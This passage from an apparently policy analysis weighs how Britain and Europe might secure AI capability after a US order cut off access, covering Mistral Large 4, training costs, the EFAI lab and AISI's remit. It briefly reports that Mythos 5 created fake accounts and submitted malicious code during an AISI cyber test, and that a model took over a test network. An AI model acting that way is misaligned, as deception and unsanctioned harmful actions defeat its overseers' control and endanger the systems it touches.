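Large 4 scored 51 percent on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws in code. The chart Mistral published with the weights appears to show two Chinese open models scoring higher, at 56 and 57 percent, although Stock called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular". LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that outside tests supported Mistral's claims about security but showed weaknesses in programming. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telephone company, plans to test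 the model thoroughly.

These figures can't be compared with AISI's tests, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks. The figures may be more relevant to a bank, which needs a model to find and repair flaws in code. It can now do that work with a European model on its own machines.

Mistral trained Large 4 on a cluster in France that draws 10 megawatts. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts. The cost of chips and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per frontier model at the end of that year.

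However, the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If a model takes $400 million of computing to train today, matching it should cost about $50 million in two years, even if chips don't improve. As Woodward and Rogoyski put it, a determined country can therefore always build last year's model.

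Ginis and colleagues, writing just after the June shutdown, thought Europe could not compete at the top. They reasoned that developers with the best models use them to build the next ones, which helps them stay ahead, and that a government that reserves its best AI for Americans would be unlikely to sell foreigners the chips to train a rival. China's experience only partly supports this view, because Chinese developers still trail after years under American chip controls, but only by months. Large 4's results suggest Europe could reach a similar position, at least in some kinds of work.

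### Pooling resources

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that middle-sized economies build frontier models together. They belong to a working group at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament. They argue that a country like Sweden must now either adopt foreign models and depend on the states that control them, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

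Under the plan, a few countries would start by sharing costs, decisions and access, and others could join later. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while another member might contribute computing power or specialised data. The members would use distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model, so no single site would need all the power.

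Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey don't estimate what the plan would cost, but they acknowledge its limits. Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing capacity in operation as the United States, and pooling that capacity would not add any chips. Nobody has yet shown that the newest methods of distributed training work at the scale of the largest frontier models.

Their title refers to a second argument. In July, Mythos 5 created fake accounts and submitted malicious code during AISI's cyber test. They argue that preventing such behaviour requires decisions during training, such as rewarding honesty, and that a country which only uses a model has no part in those decisions. (They also write that ENISA had Mythos 5 before the June order, which the agency's own statements contradict, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

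The claim is partly right. AISI doesn't learn how developers train their models, so there is a lot it can't correct. But access has improved safety somewhat, since an attack that American and British testers devised led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. A partnership would also control only its own models, so even if it trained an honest Swedish-French model, Mythos would be as dangerous to Swedes and the French as before. The world would also have one more developer racing towards the frontier. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not favour safety by default.

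On 2 December seven European countries launched something similar, EFAI, a joint research laboratory for what the French presidency calls sovereign AI (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). It will be a non-profit with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

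The private money comes to €160 million a year, while a single frontier training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Free computing time would make this money go further, because chips account for half to two thirds of the cost of developing a model. EFAI could probably do good research and train a model somewhat behind the frontier, but it could not keep up with Anthropic on this budget.

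Other European money has broader aims. In September, 19 EU countries began a joint industrial AI project worth over €10 billion, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. In November, CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a €50 billion plan. Brussels was still considering it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*. On 30 November, an EU envoy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Several of those months will have passed before EFAI opens.

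Funding also has to attract skilled people. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with most of the drop in the last year or so. European laboratories may therefore find it easier to keep their own graduates than they did a few years ago.

### A broader job for AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) temporarily lost early access to some new American models in the autumn, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it should depend less on such access. One proposal is to support the British companies that check AI systems for customers. AISI could develop its testing software, Inspect, into an industry standard and help set requirements for anyone who tests AI in power stations or hospitals. The national accreditation service would then certify the companies that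 met them.

The government estimates that this industry, which now adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. It has set up an £11 million fund for new methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to work with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, to study verification and ways to identify and trace AI agents. They argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

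The plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and it could spread a small technical staff too thinly, as its proponents acknowledge. Neither proposal would show ministers what an unreleased American model can do.

AISI already tests open-weight models. It could also, without anyone's permission, tell British hospitals and banks which ones are good enough to keep in reserve and how to run them safely. Woodward and Rogoyski think that being able to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models a country can get matters more than being able to train them. They estimate that testing and the staff for it cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which even a small country could afford, especially if it shared the cost with neighbours.

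### Security without a frontier model

Installing updates, changing default passwords, separating networks and watching for intruders all work without Washington's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski believe that a pound spent on these measures almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. They cite a March 2026 NCSC finding that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The models in that test were weaker than Mythos, but a hospital that monitors its network at night would still have a chance to stop an attack that no update could have prevented.

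Basic security practices have limits. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network, which was well protected but had nobody actively defending it. That result is a better argument for active monitoring than for abandoning the basics. Organisations that write their own software also need a way to find its flaws, which passwords and updates don't provide.

### Testing the layers on 12 June

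The table shows what each measure would have done for three organisations on the evening of the order. Two of them, a hospital and a bank, are invented. Both had just started using Fable 5 but did not have Mythos.

| Measure | British hospital | German bank | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with Anthropic | Compensation at best | Compensation at best | Still negotiating |
| Promise by the US government | Useful if kept, but not essential | Useful if kept | The only route to Mythos 5 |
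| Second American supplier | Full replacement for most work | Good replacement | Another strong model to test |
| Open model on domestic computers | Weaker replacement | Weaker, but code stays in the bank | Practice, but no knowledge of Mythos |
| European frontier model | Did not exist | Did not exist | Did not exist |
| Ordinary cyber security | Unaffected by the order | Unaffected by the order | Unaffected by the order |

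The hospital lost very little. It could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which had been available to it a week earlier, or switch to GPT-5.5. It buys most of its software, so its safety depended on installing its suppliers' patches and keeping backups. A national service running an open model would have been useful for confidential patient letters, with or without an American order.

The bank had more to lose because its programmers maintain payment software that nobody outside the bank repairs. The bank could also use GPT-5.5, and by May OpenAI had given several large European firms access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June, an open model on the bank's own machines would have been worse at the work because neither Kimi K3 nor Large 4 had been released. By December, running an open model was a much better option. A bank that bought the machines in June would have had them ready for Large 4 in October and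 Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

ENISA's position was different because it wanted to learn what Mythos could do, which it could not fully learn from any other model. Only a promise from Washington that included an exemption for allied cyber agencies could have kept ENISA's route to Mythos 5 open during the order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend such an exemption to the American government. It would not have settled the terms of use, which ENISA and Anthropic were still negotiating long after the order ended.

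A broader order would reverse much of this ranking. If the United States had cut foreigners off from all its frontier models, the hospital and the bank would have lost GPT-5.5 as well as Fable 5, and the stored open model would have been their best remaining tool. The reserve's modest benefit in June is not a reason to forgo it, because it is insurance against this less likely but far more damaging event.

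### What is possible within two years

Britain can do several of these things alone. It can run open models for its hospitals on public computers, have AISI test them, and raise the standard of ordinary security. A consortium of British firms is also building an open national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. The model won't rival Mythos, because Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts and a frontier cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which began investing £500 million in British AI companies in April, can't close that gap either.

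The EU can do what most of its members can't afford separately. It can fill at least some gigafactories with chips, pay for EFAI and negotiate with Washington as one large customer. It could also build a testing body as good as AISI, which would meet CEPS's call for in-house cyber tests. At $50 million a year, ten years of such testing would cost less than 5 percent of the public money for the gigafactories. Of the EU's options, a testing body would do the most to help ENISA get early access, because developers have given such access to testers who were useful to them.

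Neither the United Kingdom nor the European Union is likely to train a model that equals the best American one by the end of 2028. Britain's new supercomputer is due in 2030, EFAI has not opened, and bidding for the EU's gigafactories opened only in July. Neither government can make advanced AI chips on its own in that time, and neither can stop a US president from issuing another order like the one in June.
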